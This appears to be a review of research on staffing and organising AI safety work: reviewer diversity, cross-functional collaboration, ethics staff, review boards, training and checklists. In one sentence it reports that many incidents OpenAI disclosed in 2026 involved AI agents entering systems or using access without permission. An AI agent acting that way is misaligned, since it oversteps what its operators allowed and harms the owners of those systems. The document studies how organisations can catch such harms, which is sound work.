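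Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of that benefit came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when the data were good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced the bias in their algorithms, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. A company that sends its engineers expert guidance should therefore check whether they have used it. An expert on the team could do that, although the experiment did not test this.

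Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on an implicit bias test wrote less biased code than other engineers. A company therefore can't expect to remove bias from its software just by hiring a few women.

Demographics did affect which mistakes people made. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to coincide than a man's and a woman's, so averaging predictions across genders produced better results. Averaging helps more when errors are less correlated. If two predictions have errors of the same size with a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either one alone. Averaging therefore removes half the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but only a tenth at a correlation of 0.8.

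This finding concerns gender, and it leaves out the friction Keller observed because the researchers averaged the predictions of people who had never worked together. The reasoning could also apply to professions, since an engineer and a lawyer have probably learned to make different mistakes, but the experiment included no lawyers.

### Who notices which harms

Some newer studies compare what different people notice in AI output. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues asked physicians and specialists in health equity (fair access to health across groups) to judge answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. On a mix of ordinary medical questions and questions meant to provoke bias, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of answers and the equity specialists in 22.0%. On a larger set of questions designed to reveal inequity, the rates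 were nearly equal, at 14.1% for physicians and 12.6% for the specialists.

The first result supports adding an equity specialist to a team of physicians, but the second shows that the benefit depends on what people are reviewing. The comparison is also based on reports of bias, not confirmed harms. Some of the specialists' additional reports may have been false alarms, and two groups that reported bias at the same rate may have objected to different answers.

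*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* also used a mixed group but gives less detail about its composition. In the study, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tried to make versions of ChatGPT fail on realistic clinical cases. Of 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate, but we can't tell from that figure how many of the problems engineers would have found alone. A second result matters more for staffing, because 21.5% of the responses that were appropriate in the older GPT-3.5 were inappropriate in updated models. A company that pays clinicians for only one review before launch may miss faults introduced by the next update.

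Experts in the same profession can disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would be perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they explained that they worked from different clinical approaches, which put safety first, stressed keeping the person engaged, or gave more weight to culture. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent the profession, but the study shows that what a company treats as dangerous could depend heavily on which psychiatrist it hires.

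People without the relevant expertise may judge a technical danger by how a request is worded. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 15,000 ratings of 150 potentially harmful prompts from 100 people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording sometimes received ratings 100 points apart. The paper warns that raters may not know enough about nuclear reactors or cyberattacks to judge whether an answer would help someone do damage. If engineers choose safeguards based on such ratings, an attacker may only have to rephrase a request to get past them.

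Demographic background also affects what people consider harmful. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which men found the same responses less toxic than women did, and argues that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. This does not contradict Cowgill's finding that women's code was no less biased than men's, because recognising a harmful image and correcting skewed training data are different skills.

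Members of the public can help in another way, by showing a company that its product fails in ordinary use, and they don't need professional expertise to do it. *Reality Check* (2025) notes that they may use a product for purposes its designers never intended, or in languages and dialects that expert testers do not speak.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

A new reviewer is most useful when she finds hazards that her colleagues miss. The following example uses simple probability and illustrative numbers to show how much this matters.

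If one reviewer finds a hazard with probability p1, another finds it with probability p2, and both find it with probability p12, then at least one finds it with probability p1 + p2 − p12. Suppose an engineer finds 50% of the hazards in a design and a lawyer finds 30%. If their findings are independent, they both find the same 15% (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15), so together they find 50 + 30 − 15 = 65%.

A second engineer who also finds 50% of the hazards could replace the lawyer. Because the two engineers trained in the same way, we assume a correlation of 0.8 between their finds. The chance that both find a given hazard is then 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.45, so together they find 50 + 50 − 45 = 55%. The second engineer adds only 5 percentage points to the first engineer's 50%, compared with 15 for the lawyer, even though she finds fewer hazards on her own.

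The lawyer's advantage depends on how similar the two engineers are. If the correlation between their finds were below 0.4, the second engineer would add more than the lawyer. Her contribution also depends on her overlap with the first engineer, and could range from nothing, if she noticed only hazards he had already found, to 30 points, if she noticed only those he had missed.

Finding a hazard protects people only if someone raises it and the team fixes it. Suppose engineers raise 90% of the hazards they find and the team fixes 80% of those, so 72% of the hazards they find get fixed. Suppose also that the lawyer, who is new and unsure of the technical vocabulary, raises only half of the hazards that she alone finds and the team fixes 40% of those, so only 20% get fixed. The table shows what each second reviewer adds in a design with 100 hazards.

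| Second reviewer | Additional hazards found | Share raised and fixed | Additional hazards fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 72% | 3.6 |
| Lawyer, if the team treats her like an engineer | 15 | 72% | 10.8 |
| Lawyer, if she hesitates and the team often ignores her | 15 | 20% | 3.0 |

In the last row, the company hires someone who finds three times as many new hazards as a second engineer would, but its product is slightly less safe than if it had hired the engineer. She is the better choice only if the team fixes more than 24% of the hazards only she finds. Earlier research on psychological safety suggests this problem is realistic, since staff with lower status often feel less safe speaking up.

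A team can also find more problems without changing its members by using better methods for working together. In the *AI LEGO* study (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six cross-functional teams identified 195% more harmful design choices with a shared planning tool than with ordinary documents.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, even though a reviewer who objected to everything would find every hazard and still be useless. It also treats all hazards as equally serious, but a lawyer who finds one fatal flaw may be more useful than an engineer who finds ten cosmetic ones.

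A company can replace the invented numbers with rough estimates of its own. It could take a dozen old designs whose faults were discovered later and ask people who don't know what went wrong to review the designs separately. Comparing their lists with the known faults would show what each person finds, how much their findings overlap and how many false alarms they raise. A dozen designs are too few to give precise figures, but they could reveal that two expensive reviewers nearly always notice the same things.

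### Whom to add first

The best discipline to add first depends on who is already on the team. These examples are for a team of machine learning engineers and a product manager. The choices rest partly on the studies above and partly on judgement, because apparently no one has run an experiment that randomly adds different professions to AI teams and counts the hazards they catch.

A team building a medical tool should first add a clinician who regularly treats the patients the tool will affect. Engineers can check whether an answer matches a textbook, but they are unlikely to know how a frightened patient will interpret it. If the product deals with suicide or another subject on which clinicians disagree, the company should get a second clinician's opinion before it hires from another field. The psychiatrists' disagreements suggest that a second person from the same profession can add more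 than the example of the two engineers implies.

A health equity specialist should come next, or first if the team already includes physicians. This specialist might have questioned the American model that used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. The specialist could also help write the test questions, which the company can reuse after every update.

A team building a hiring tool should first add someone who understands how people got into the training data, such as a statistician or an occupational psychologist. Past employees are not a random sample of applicants, and in the Cowgill experiment, fixing that kind of flaw reduced bias more than reminding or instructing the engineers did. The researchers had everyone's true test scores, which most companies lack. A company's hiring tool may instead learn from managers' performance ratings, which can be biased even if the sample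 is complete. An occupational psychologist would know to ask how managers produced those ratings.

An employment lawyer should join before the tool evaluates any real applicants, because she may recognise that a feature is unlawful even when it makes predictions more accurate. Having both men and women build models and averaging the models' predictions would also help, since their errors overlap less. This is a reason for demographic diversity among the engineers, but the team still needs the psychologist and the lawyer.

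No single domain expert is enough for a frontier model, because people will use it for almost anything. The company should first hire for the most severe harm that its staff cannot judge. Machine learning engineers often know something about computer security but rarely much about growing viruses, so a biologist with laboratory experience is a sensible first choice if the company already employs security specialists. She can tell whether an alarming answer would help someone make a weapon, and notice when a dull one contains the missing step.

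If the company has no security specialists, it should hire them first for any model that acts as an agent. Many of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 involved agents entering systems or using access without permission. The company can keep a list of other experts, such as psychiatrists or speakers of less common languages, and call on them for particular tests. This costs less than hiring them all, and it lets them stay in contact with their own fields.

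Companies may have few domain experts to call on. *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 15 people involved in red-teaming generative AI. Most were researchers, engineers or professional red-teamers, and only one was a domain expert. The interviewers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the share of domain experts may be higher elsewhere.

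## Getting engineers, designers, lawyers and domain experts to work together

A nurse on an AI team can prevent harm only if she sees the design before the engineers commit to it and they understand her objection well enough to act on it. Many teams meet neither condition. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who build AI products.

### One product from problem statement to release

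Suppose a company wants to build a tool that reads patients' messages to their clinic and moves the urgent ones to the top of a nurse's list. The team has machine learning engineers, a designer, a product manager, a lawyer and a nurse who used to answer such messages. A clinical safety lead, who is not responsible for the launch date, settles questions of medical risk.

| Stage | Who must be present | What they need from one another | Who decides if they disagree |
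|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Nurse, designer, engineer, product manager | The engineer needs to know what happens to a patient whose message waits. The nurse needs to know what a model can't reliably detect. | Product manager, unless the safety lead rules out the use |
| Requirements | Everyone | The engineer needs each legal or clinical duty in a form he can test. The lawyer needs to know what the tool does with each message. | Safety lead on tolerable errors, lawyer on what the law forbids, product manager on the rest |
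| Data | Engineer, nurse, lawyer | The engineer needs to know how the clinic decided which past messages were urgent. The lawyer needs to know where patients' records will go. | Safety lead on what counts as urgent, lawyer on access to records |
| Building and testing | Engineer, nurse, designer | The nurse needs to read the messages the model got wrong. The designer needs to know how far users can trust each ranking. | Safety lead |
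| Release | Everyone | Anyone with an open objection needs a written answer. | Safety lead, who can delay the launch |
| Use | Engineer, nurse, designer, clinic staff | The engineer needs reports of missed messages. Clinic staff need to know when an update changes the ranking. | Whoever is on duty can switch the tool off, and the safety lead decides when it returns |

No study has tested this allocation of decisions. Like the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, it keeps judgements of risk separate from the schedule.

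The evidence is better on what happens when the right people are missing. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 people in 28 organisations that build software with machine learning components. In 13 of the organisations, staff built a model first and then designed a product around it. Another 13 started from the product, and two developed the product and model in parallel. One model-first team's customers liked the results but not how the system looked or worked. Managers sometimes promised results that no model could deliver, and one wanted to claim that a model would produce no false positives. The two organisations that worked in parallel had fewer of these problems because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early, but two organisations are too few to prove much.

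The people building a model rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. Only two interviewees on these teams had received any requirement about fairness. In the clinic example, if nobody writes down that the tool must work for patients with limited English, the engineers have no particular reason to test whether it does.

Data caused the most disputes. One team had to build a model from a 50-row spreadsheet. An interviewee on that team wanted to spend a week or two with one person who understood the data, because without constant contact the team misread things and built on its mistakes. Similar mistakes could easily happen with the clinic's old messages. If the records mark a message as urgent whenever a nurse phoned back the same day, the model will partly learn how busy the nurses were.

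Often no one was responsible for testing the whole product. Several data scientists thought their job was done once they had delivered an accurate model, and several product teams had no plan for testing the system around it. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected data on how the product behaved in use. Even if a model ranks every message correctly, patients' important messages can be missed if the screen shows only the ten newest, and neither the engineer nor the designer will discover this alone. Even ordinary words caused confusion. "Performance" may mean accuracy to a data scientist, but many software engineers take it to mean response time.

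These interviews predate the spread of generative AI and include only two domain experts. Nahar and colleagues chose to recruit mostly outside the largest technology companies, which tended to assign responsibilities more clearly. The findings probably apply better to a hospital supplier than to a frontier AI company.

### Why specialists struggle to use one another's work

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies found similar difficulties across a much wider literature. Engineers often can't explain the results of a fairness test to designers, managers or compliance staff, and people trained in law, ethics or design often can't turn a policy into something an engineer can build. The review reports that generative AI has made both problems worse, because its possible outputs are so varied that teams struggle to define what a fair output is.

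In the clinic example, the engineer might report that the model catches 94% of urgent messages. The nurse can do little with that figure alone. If the engineer adds that the model would miss about three messages a month in a clinic that gets 50 urgent ones, she can ask which three, and whether they would wait an hour or a weekend.

The lawyer might write that the tool must not disadvantage patients with limited English. The engineer can't test this until the two of them agree which patients count, which errors matter and how large a difference is too large. Suppose they decide that the share of urgent messages the tool misses may be at most two percentage points higher for these patients than for others. If the true miss rates were 8% and 6%, an ordinary statistical test would need about 2,500 urgent messages from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 a month,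 one clinic would need more than four years to collect 2,500. The lawyer can't know this when she chooses the number, so the engineer has to help her choose it.

Teams usually bring in users and domain experts late. Deng and colleagues found that companies have involved users more since 2023, but mostly after settling the core features, and often through a designer who speaks for them. Domain experts are expensive and short of time. In healthcare, privacy rules also made it hard for developers to show clinicians the data they wanted advice on.

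More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. A similar number found that even people assigned to the work lacked the expertise or training for it. These totals show how often researchers heard the complaints, not what share of companies have the problem, and many of the studies relied on interviews with similar kinds of people. Still, the complaints are hard to dismiss because researchers kept hearing them from 2019 to 2025. Lack of time made the other problems worse, since some practitioners could only test for bias superficially before a deadline.

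### How practitioners cope, and what has changed

Wesley Deng, the review's first author, had earlier studied how people work around these obstacles. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Many had taken on the work of translating between disciplines, which was outside their job descriptions. A data scientist in healthcare and his user research colleagues wrote a glossary that explained fairness measures using real situations. A product manager turned some of her regular team meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", where engineers and user-facing staff reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives together and agreed what each meant for customers.

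Others attached their work to something the company already required. One data scientist's checklist on racial bias had been repeatedly rejected when a colleague suggested adding its questions to the privacy assessment that every team had to complete before a launch. This worked, and people from other teams began asking to help. But the data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to fund fairness work in its own right. The approach also depends on a strong privacy process, and everyone who described using it worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees.

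User-facing staff often translated their concerns into numbers because engineers paid attention to numbers. One manager scored models from 1 to 10 and found that engineers disliked low scores. Several participants thought such scores left out much of what fairness means. For the clinic tool, a score of 8 would not show that it lost two points because it did poorly with patients who describe chest pain in unusual words.

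The participants had all chosen to work on fairness, so they may have made more effort than most of their colleagues. According to the 2026 review, some of this improvised work has since become part of people's jobs. Designers and programme managers now often coordinate work on transparency across roles, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Companies have also set up cross-functional committees. But the review found that staffing for this work still lags far behind staffing for model development, and that start-ups have the most trouble supporting it.

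### Boundary objects

A boundary object is a shared document, diagram or tool that people from different disciplines can each read and use in their own way. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the idea in 1989, in a study of a natural history museum at Berkeley. Amateur collectors there worked with maps of California that showed trails and campsites, and professional biologists worked with maps that showed ecological zones. Because the maps shared the same outline, each group could use what the other had found.

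For the clinic tool, a table of missed messages could serve the same purpose. Each row would list the message, the model's ranking, the delay and the likely consequence. An engineer, a nurse and a lawyer could all use it without first agreeing on a theory of fairness. The engineer could look for patterns in the errors, the nurse could judge the danger, and the lawyer could check whether one group of patients appears too often.

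Such a document helps only while it matches the product. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documenting both the whole system and each component in terms that every role understands. The owner of each part should approve the documentation, and the team should track any changes. One interviewee's workplace had one software engineer for every four machine learning scientists, so the engineers had little time to help the scientists in person.

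### The AI LEGO experiment

Wu and colleagues built and tested a boundary object for AI teams. They first interviewed four AI developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight thought someone with technical expertise should write the first plan for a product, but five described problems when that plan reached people in other roles. All eight also preferred a plan divided into stages of development to a plain description.

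The result was AI LEGO, a web tool in which a developer fills in a block for each stage, from formulating the problem to collecting feedback. Each block has a question for the developer, such as where the training data will come from. A designer or product manager reviewing the same block sees a different question, such as whether the measures of success are sufficient. The full version also has personas, for which the reviewer describes someone the product might affect and the language model GPT-4 writes that person's likely concerns about the plan.

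Eighteen practitioners took part in the test, in six teams of one developer, one product manager and one designer. Each developer planned three products, using a different tool for each. Wu and colleagues had based the products on real AI incidents and removed the names. One tool, included for comparison, was Google Docs with a table from Microsoft's Harms Modeling framework, which prompts people to think about possible harms. The order of the tools varied between teams. The product manager and the designer then reviewed the plans separately, spending about 15 minutes on each, and listed design choices that could cause harm.

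| Tool | Average number of harmful design choices per reviewer | Median likelihood of harm, on a four-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with Harms Modeling | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO, stages only | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO, stages and personas | 5.6 | 3.25 |

The main result, 195% more harmful design choices, compares the full tool with Google Docs. The stages alone produced about half of that gain, raising the average from 1.9 to 3.7, and the personas added another 1.9. Both increases were statistically significant.

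Two of the authors rated how likely each harm was, without knowing which tool the reviewer had used. Their first ratings agreed moderately well (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they settled differences by discussion. Reviewers using the stages found harms that were rated more likely than those found by reviewers using Google Docs, but adding personas made no significant further difference. Severity did not differ significantly between the tools. The personas therefore seem to have helped people think of more harms, but not clearly more likely or more severe ones.

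Even the effect of the stages is not fully explained, because the experiment cannot show whether the prompts led developers to write clearer plans or the questions helped reviewers read them. A company could sensibly start with a staged worksheet, because it needs no language model and produced the only significant improvement in likelihood.

Only 12 people reviewed plans in this test, all of them in the United States. Teammates did not know one another and never discussed the plans together, so the experiment left out most of what makes joint work difficult. A tool with more questions will also tend to produce longer lists of harms. Above all, nobody checked whether a developer would have changed a design in response to the harms identified, or whether the changes would have protected anyone.

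Two participants also worried that the personas lacked real-world context or accuracy. An invented patient may remind the designer to consider people with poor eyesight, but she can learn only from real patients that some of them send urgent messages through a daughter's account. Wu and colleagues present the personas as a starting point, not a substitute for consulting the people a product affects.

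### Specialists inside each team

Companies can put specialists inside each product team, gather them in a central group, or convene them as a review board. No study has compared these arrangements directly.

A specialist inside the team sees decisions as the team makes them. Most of the evidence for embedding specialists comes from the translation work that Deng and colleagues described in 2023. That work includes co-evaluation meetings, which depend on people who know the product and see one another often. But putting specialists on the same team is not enough. Nahar and colleagues describe an eight-person team, building a health product for a government client, whose only data scientist felt isolated, and a team's only nurse or lawyer might feel the same way.

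The usual failure is that the specialist's extra work goes unnoticed. One engineer wrote an introduction to AI fairness in their spare time because colleagues kept asking the same questions. It became standard material for new employees, but the engineer said leaders usually overlooked such work. In most of the participants' organisations, annual evaluations did not count fairness work. Some colleagues also stopped working on fairness once a specialist took it up, which left one person to hold the whole team responsible. An embedded specialist who reports to the product manager also depends on someone who wants the product to launch.

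### A central safety or ethics group

A central group can develop expertise that no single team could fund. Its members don't report to the product manager, but they often have to persuade that manager to listen. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The ethics staff's coworkers were usually friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for advice only after training a model, when changes would delay the launch. Advice was easier to use when a team asked for it at the design stage.

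Because they lacked authority, ethics staff relied on charm and personal contacts. One avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help teams make a better product. Teams listened to her, but relying on personal contacts meant that similar hazards could be treated differently depending on who knew whom. Reorganisations then separated staff from their contacts. An intern at one company had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried.

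Some teams never consulted their company's fairness team. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed it, and that ethical problems rarely arose because the company was well managed. However, academics had publicly criticised racial bias in the company's algorithms several times.

The interviews also show that individuals bear the risk when a central group has responsibility without power. Companies judged staff on launches and product metrics, so anyone who argued for a delay risked their career. One man left the company where he had started the AI ethics work after realising that he would have to become a whistleblower, with no protection, if a serious problem appeared near a launch. Ethics staff from marginalised groups often felt a stronger duty to speak up and faced more hostility when they did. Several participants cited the widely reported departure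 of Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist, from Google as evidence of the danger.

Only four of the 25 participants worked in machine learning without an ethics role, so the study mainly records one side of these disputes. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who didn't take part may have had better or worse experiences. Still, a company can remove much of the personal risk by making early review compulsory and giving a named senior person the decision to delay, so that a junior specialist doesn't have to fight for a delay.

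### A review board

An algorithm review board brings several disciplines together to judge a product, and it can have the power to reject it. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science and found eight such boards. Four were in healthcare, two in finance, one in government and one in a technology company. Members included clinicians, privacy officers, statisticians, lawyers and data scientists.

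Both finance boards and three of the four healthcare boards could decide whether a project went ahead. The finance boards decided by consensus. Of the three healthcare boards, one used a majority vote, one required unanimity, and one left the decision to its co-chairs. The government and technology boards had no power to decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position.

Review times varied widely. At one finance company, the board approved low-risk models almost instantly and took two weeks to a month on complex ones. A health organisation could take more than a year to approve a tool that would work with patient records. Several boards relied on volunteers, and one struggled to get timely contributions because members' main jobs came first. Some boards read only the documents that developers gave them, or reviewed a project only when its developers asked, so they can miss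 products whose developers see no problem.

Hadley and colleagues concluded that boards were among the more effective arrangements, but they based this on practitioners' accounts. None of the interviewees could give a clear threshold for success. Some counted reviews or overdue findings, and one pointed to the absence of public failures. Healthcare and finance also have strong regulators and a long history of formal review, so a board may accomplish less in a young AI company.

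Four interviewees worked where a single executive could approve algorithms. This made approval fast and responsibility clear, but interviewees worried about overwork, conflicts of interest and what would happen when the executive left.

Because each of the three arrangements has weaknesses, combining them seems more promising than using any one alone. Specialists could work inside product teams but report to a central group, which would set their pay and protect them when they object. A board would decide only high-risk cases and disputes that a team can't resolve. This would cost more than a single arrangement, and a company of 30 people may have to settle for one outside clinician with a written right to delay the launch.

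### The lawyer's two roles

The lawyer on the clinic team can identify the safety requirements in privacy, discrimination and medical device law. Legal duties get attention that ethical ones often don't, and the 2026 review found that practitioners often cite the risk of breaking a regulation to get money and staff for their work. The lawyer can help less where the law is unclear or doesn't address a problem. One of Ali's interviewees said that unclear law made it difficult to argue for any particular change.

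Part of a lawyer's job is to protect the company from lawsuits, which can limit what engineers learn from both tests and incidents. One of Hadley's interviewees complained that audit documents are useless once they are withheld under legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential.

A review can also reduce the company's legal risk without making the product safer. Deng and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to vague discrimination law. The employers set up formal procedures, which courts then treated as signs of good faith even where little had changed in practice. A lawyer could therefore honestly recommend an AI review board to reduce legal risk, even if the board never found a safety problem.

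A company with enough lawyers can have one help engineers write requirements and another handle claims. In a smaller company, the lawyer should make clear which kind of advice she is giving. In either case, a lawyer's approval should mean that a product is lawful, and the safety lead should still decide whether it is safe. Shared documents can also help. The review describes an impact assessment template that researchers designed with developers and compliance specialists. It matched the requirements of the EU's AI Act, and developers could use it within their normal work.

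### Signs of token participation

The date of a specialist's first meeting is often the clearest sign of how much they can influence the design. If a nurse joins after the engineers have trained the model, she can comment on the wording on the screen but not on which cases the tool flags as urgent.

Another bad sign is when colleagues also treat her contribution as a one-time task. In the 2023 interviews, a data scientist invited to a second design workshop on fairness asked whether the team had already done that and found the answer. Another participant described discussions of fairness at the start of each season as "almost like an empty gesture". Models and data change, so an answer from the first workshop may be wrong after later updates.

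Engineers who ask a specialist only what score they need to pass may be trying to end the conversation. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that engineers who received a fairness tool would ask whether the target was 80% or 85%. Engineers eventually need a target, but the team should be able to explain why it chose that target and which patients the target leaves at risk.

A manager can check for all of this by asking each specialist to name one thing in the team's last release that changed because of her. If the lawyer, the designer and the nurse can name only meetings they attended, their participation was token.

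## Training, checklists and review in daily engineering

Engineers can treat safety routines as a formality too. A company can easily prove that its engineers finished a course or signed a checklist, but not that they now write or release anything differently. In the few studies on this, the routines that lasted had usually become part of work engineers had to do anyway.

### Testing a code of ethics

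The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide decisions about software. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The rest read only that the culture was built on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, such as deciding how much data to collect about users.

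Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to participants' answers in any of the 11 situations. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced pollution only during official tests. Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code said they would write such software, compared with 38% of those who had not.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 27 percentage points in any one situation. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit, but the result is still discouraging for companies whose ethics training consists of reading and signing a document.

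News stories may have more effect. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may already be more careful. Still, a company that already writes incident reviews could base its training on them with little extra work.

Few later experiments have studied people who build or use AI. In one, Cowgill found that reminding engineers about bias did little to reduce it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes another, by Serafini and colleagues, in which developers often trusted insecure code from ChatGPT, but security prompts and warnings reduced their use of it. Those warnings reached developers while they were deciding whether to use the code, which an annual course cannot do.

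### Security workshops with development teams

Workshops seem more promising when a team works on its own product. Weir, Becker and colleagues, in *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, ran a three-month programme that took each of three development teams 24 to 58 person-hours in total. The teams discussed who might attack their software and how, then decided what to do about it.

Team A added a tool to its build process to check outside software components for known flaws. It also began reviewing common vulnerabilities one at a time, and had one member secretly insert flaws to see whether code reviewers would catch them. Team B, which trained students and knew little about security, began assessing threats at the start of its projects. Team C already had good practices and made no identifiable changes.

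A year later, only Teams A and B answered the researchers' questions. Team A still used the automatic check but had stopped reviewing vulnerabilities because it had no time to fix the ones people found. It had also dropped the secret saboteur after someone was accused of sabotage over a genuine mistake. Team B now had a security item on its code review form and taught new students to assess threats. The study had no comparison team and relied on the developers' accounts of their own practice. Still, it is plausible that changes last longer when they have a fixed place in the team's work than when they depend on spare time.

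Product managers usually control developers' time, so a later programme aimed to help developers persuade them to make time for security. Weir, Becker and Blair tested it with 88 developers in eight organisations (*Incorporating software security*, 2022). In three short workshops, developers played a game about choosing security improvements, listed threats to their own product, and worked out how to present the fixes as business benefits. Interviews before and after showed that developers engaged product managers much better on security in four organisations and somewhat better in two others. One web company began offering its clients gold, silver and bronze levels of security, so that the price covered the work.

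The workshops may have worked better when managers led them. On a five-level scale of how far a team had adopted a practice, the four groups led by line managers rose three levels on average, and the two led by developers rose half a level. But the teams that knew least about security also gained most, and with only eight groups the two explanations are hard to separate. Weir and his co-authors suggest that managers may be better trained to lead discussions and have more power to introduce new methods. An AI company could reasonably ask team leads to run such sessions, with a specialist there to answer questions and suggest fixes as well as point out flaws. In an earlier study of 37 people on one project, a consultant exposed flaws but offered few fixes, and the results were disappointing.

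### Two studies of surgical checklists

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams paused to confirm the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the room. Deaths fell by almost half after the hospitals introduced the checklist.

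Many hospitals then adopted checklists, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results before and after 101 hospitals adopted checklists.

| | Eight hospitals, 2007–2008 | Ontario, 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
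| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Introduction | A local leader and the hospital's management backed the list, and staff fitted it to their routine | Most hospitals ran some training, under a province-wide policy |
| Evidence of use | Staff took all six of the safety steps measured for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Nearly all large community hospitals later reported 99% or 100% compliance |

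The last row suggests one reason for the different results. Even in hospitals that had volunteered for a closely supervised trial, staff still missed at least one of six basic steps for more than 40% of patients. Ontario's hospitals instead reported their own figures for how often staff completed the checklist. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* expresses doubt about such figures in its title. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands, so a completed checklist doesn't show that the team did the checks together.

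The eight hospitals also had more room to improve than Ontario's. None had held formal team briefings before, and each local leader received a report on the hospital's shortcomings before introducing the checklist. About 61% of Ontario's operations were outpatient procedures, compared with about 10% in the earlier study, so fewer Ontario patients were likely to die regardless of what the staff did.

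The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and staff may have been more careful while researchers were collecting data on them. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist probably did not halve deaths there, but it may have prevented some.

This is a reason for an AI company to start a checklist with one team, after showing that team its own recent mistakes. The company should then measure whether people do what the checklist requires. A central office that sends every team the same form and publishes completion rates is repeating Ontario's approach.

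### Checklists for AI fairness

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 AI practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They concluded that it could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and support individuals already arguing for fairness, but that people might misuse a list that did not meet their needs.

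Even a checklist designed with practitioners needs adapting. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio and colleagues studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations might adapt an AI fairness checklist to their own products. Adapting it created new work, and it was not always clear who should be responsible for that work, but discussing the changes could help a team develop a shared language for fairness. Neither study measured whether the checklist made a product fairer.

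Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI, but that these are often poorly suited to particular products and ways of working. A team should therefore expect to spend a few hours rewriting any checklist it borrows. An unchanged checklist is probably a sign that nobody has thought about how it applies.

### Safety champions

A champion is a member of a product team who spends part of her time promoting security, privacy or safety and keeps the team in touch with the company's specialists. For *Privacy Champions in Software Teams* (2021), Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea interviewed 12 privacy champions. The champions relied on informal conversations, documentation and support from managers, and they considered code reviews and practical training more instructive than general awareness courses. Their main difficulties included competing priorities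 and a lack of clear measures of success.

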